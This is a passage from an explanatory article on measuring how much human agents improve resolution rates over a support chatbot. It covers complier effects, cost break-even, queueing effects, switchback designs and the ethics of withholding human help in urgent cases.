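EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* uses "compliers" for people who take a treatment because they were offered it, and "local average treatment effect" for the average effect of the treatment on them.

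It is tempting to compare the customers who accepted with those who declined, but people who accept usually have harder problems. The following rates fit the totals above:

| | Offered a human | Not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who would accept (30%) | 84% | 64% |
| Customers who would decline (70%) | 84% | 84% |
| All | 84% | 78% |

Humans raised the resolution rate from 64% to 84% among the customers they talked to. But in the group that received the offer, customers who accepted and customers who declined have the same resolution rate, so a manager who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the humans added nothing.

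If the company extended the offer to all 7,000 contained conversations in the running example, it would make 2,100 more handovers and resolve 420 more problems. At $8 per handover and $40 per unresolved problem, the added handovers would cost $16,800 and save the same amount. They would break even because they raise the resolution rate by 20 percentage points, which is the break-even advantage in the learning-to-defer calculation. The company could do better by finding the topics where humans help most and making the offer only on those topics.

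The 420 is a net figure, since a human may also fail to solve a problem the bot would have solved. Of the 2,100 customers who would accept, 36%, or 756, would have an unresolved problem with the bot alone. If humans never made things worse, exactly 420 customers would have their problem solved by a human but not by the bot. At the other extreme, humans could solve all 756 problems the bot would leave open, but fail 336 customers the bot would have helped. Even a perfect experiment can therefore only show that the number of missed escalations among customers who would accept, under the counterfactual definition, is between 420 and 756.

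### What the offer experiment assumes

The step from 6 points to 20 assumes that the offer affects resolution only through the human. That assumption could fail if the offer reassures customers who decline it, or makes them doubt a correct answer. If the offer raised the resolution rate by 1 point among those who declined, the effect among those who accepted would be (6 − 0.7) ÷ 0.30, or about 18 points.

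The calculation also assumes that the offer never keeps a customer from reaching a human they would otherwise have reached, which seems safe. Some customers will reach a human without an offer. If 5% of the group without an offer do, the company has to divide by the difference between the two groups' shares of customers who reached a human. The effect is then 6 ÷ (0.30 − 0.05), or 24 points.

The company may want to make more offers when staff are free, or on certain topics, but it then has to account for the different offer rates. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026) warn in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that common ways of doing so can estimate different averages. In a sample of 58 people from a health-insurance lottery, three methods put the effect of coverage at 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3 additional outpatient visits. Słoczyński, Sun and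 Uysal recommend averaging the offer's effect on the outcome across all groups, then dividing by its average effect on how many people take the treatment.

The estimate for customers who accept is also much less precise than the overall estimate. With 1,000 customers in each half, the 95% interval is 2.6 to 9.4 points for the overall gain and roughly 9 to 31 points for the gain among those who accept. The company needs about 670 customers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point overall gain. If only 10% accepted and the gain among them were the same, the overall gain would be 2 points, and the company would need about 6,500 customers in each half.

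The most serious limitation is that the 20 points apply only to customers who accept human help. The parcel customer who believes the package will arrive on Thursday would probably decline, although a human might have noticed that it was lost. To include such customers, the company could have an agent review a random sample of open conversations and step in without waiting for the customer to accept. This costs more but comes closer to measuring what humans could do for all customers.

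The offer's wording and the expected wait also influence who accepts. In a survey of 400 people by Kagan and colleagues, customers described chatbots as quicker to reach and human agents as more likely to resolve the request. Offering an immediate connection will therefore attract people with small problems, while offering one after a 20-minute wait will mostly attract those who doubt the bot can help. The two offers could have different effects even with the same agents.

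### Queues

A small experiment can make humans look more useful than they would be at full scale. Extending the offer to every contained conversation would raise handovers by 70%, from 3,000 to 5,100. Unless the company hired more agents, waits would lengthen, more customers would leave the queue, and agents would have less time for each problem.

*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this with a mathematical model of a queue. Beyond a certain point, adding participants without adding staff shrinks the measured effect and can make the experiment less likely to detect an effect at all. The paper cites a trial of a program to help heart-attack survivors take their medication. The trial found no effect overall, but a later analysis found that patients who received help quickly were more likely to resume their treatment. The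 paper recommends that researchers report the level of service alongside the results. For a support company, this means publishing the wait times and staffing levels under which humans gained their 20 points.

Every customer who accepts an offer also lengthens the wait for those the bot escalated anyway, and comparing the two halves misses that harm because those customers are in neither half. One remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the company turns the offer on and off for everyone in alternating periods and compares the results for all customers, including those the bot escalated. Each period has to be long enough for the queue from the previous one to clear. *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* (Li, Johari and colleagues, 2023) shows that analyzing switchbacks with a model of the queue can be considerably more accurate than just comparing the periods. The paper models customers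 who respond to prices, so a support company would have to adapt the method.

### Urgent cases

For ordinary questions, the experiment is easy to justify. Customers who don't receive an offer get the service they would have had anyway, apart from any effect on the queue, and they can still ask for a person.

The justification fails when the company already has good reason to think that someone urgently needs a human. If reviewers have found that the bot mishandles 30% of fraud and account-access conversations, the company should escalate all the urgent ones and test the bot with scripted customers, rather than leave half of them with the bot to measure the damage more precisely. For other topics, it should decide in advance how clear the benefit of a human must be for it to stop the experiment.

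A more efficient design would offer a human to every customer and connect only a random half of those who accept. Because it compares only customers who want a human, it would need about 480 conversations instead of 1,330 to detect the same effect. But half of the people who have just said they want a human wouldn't get one, and California's law will require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect such customers to a human.

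The same restraint keeps the company from measuring the full counterfactual miss rate. That rate's denominator includes the escalated customers who did better because they reached a human. To count them by experiment, the company would have to withhold humans from a random share of the customers who seemed to need one most.
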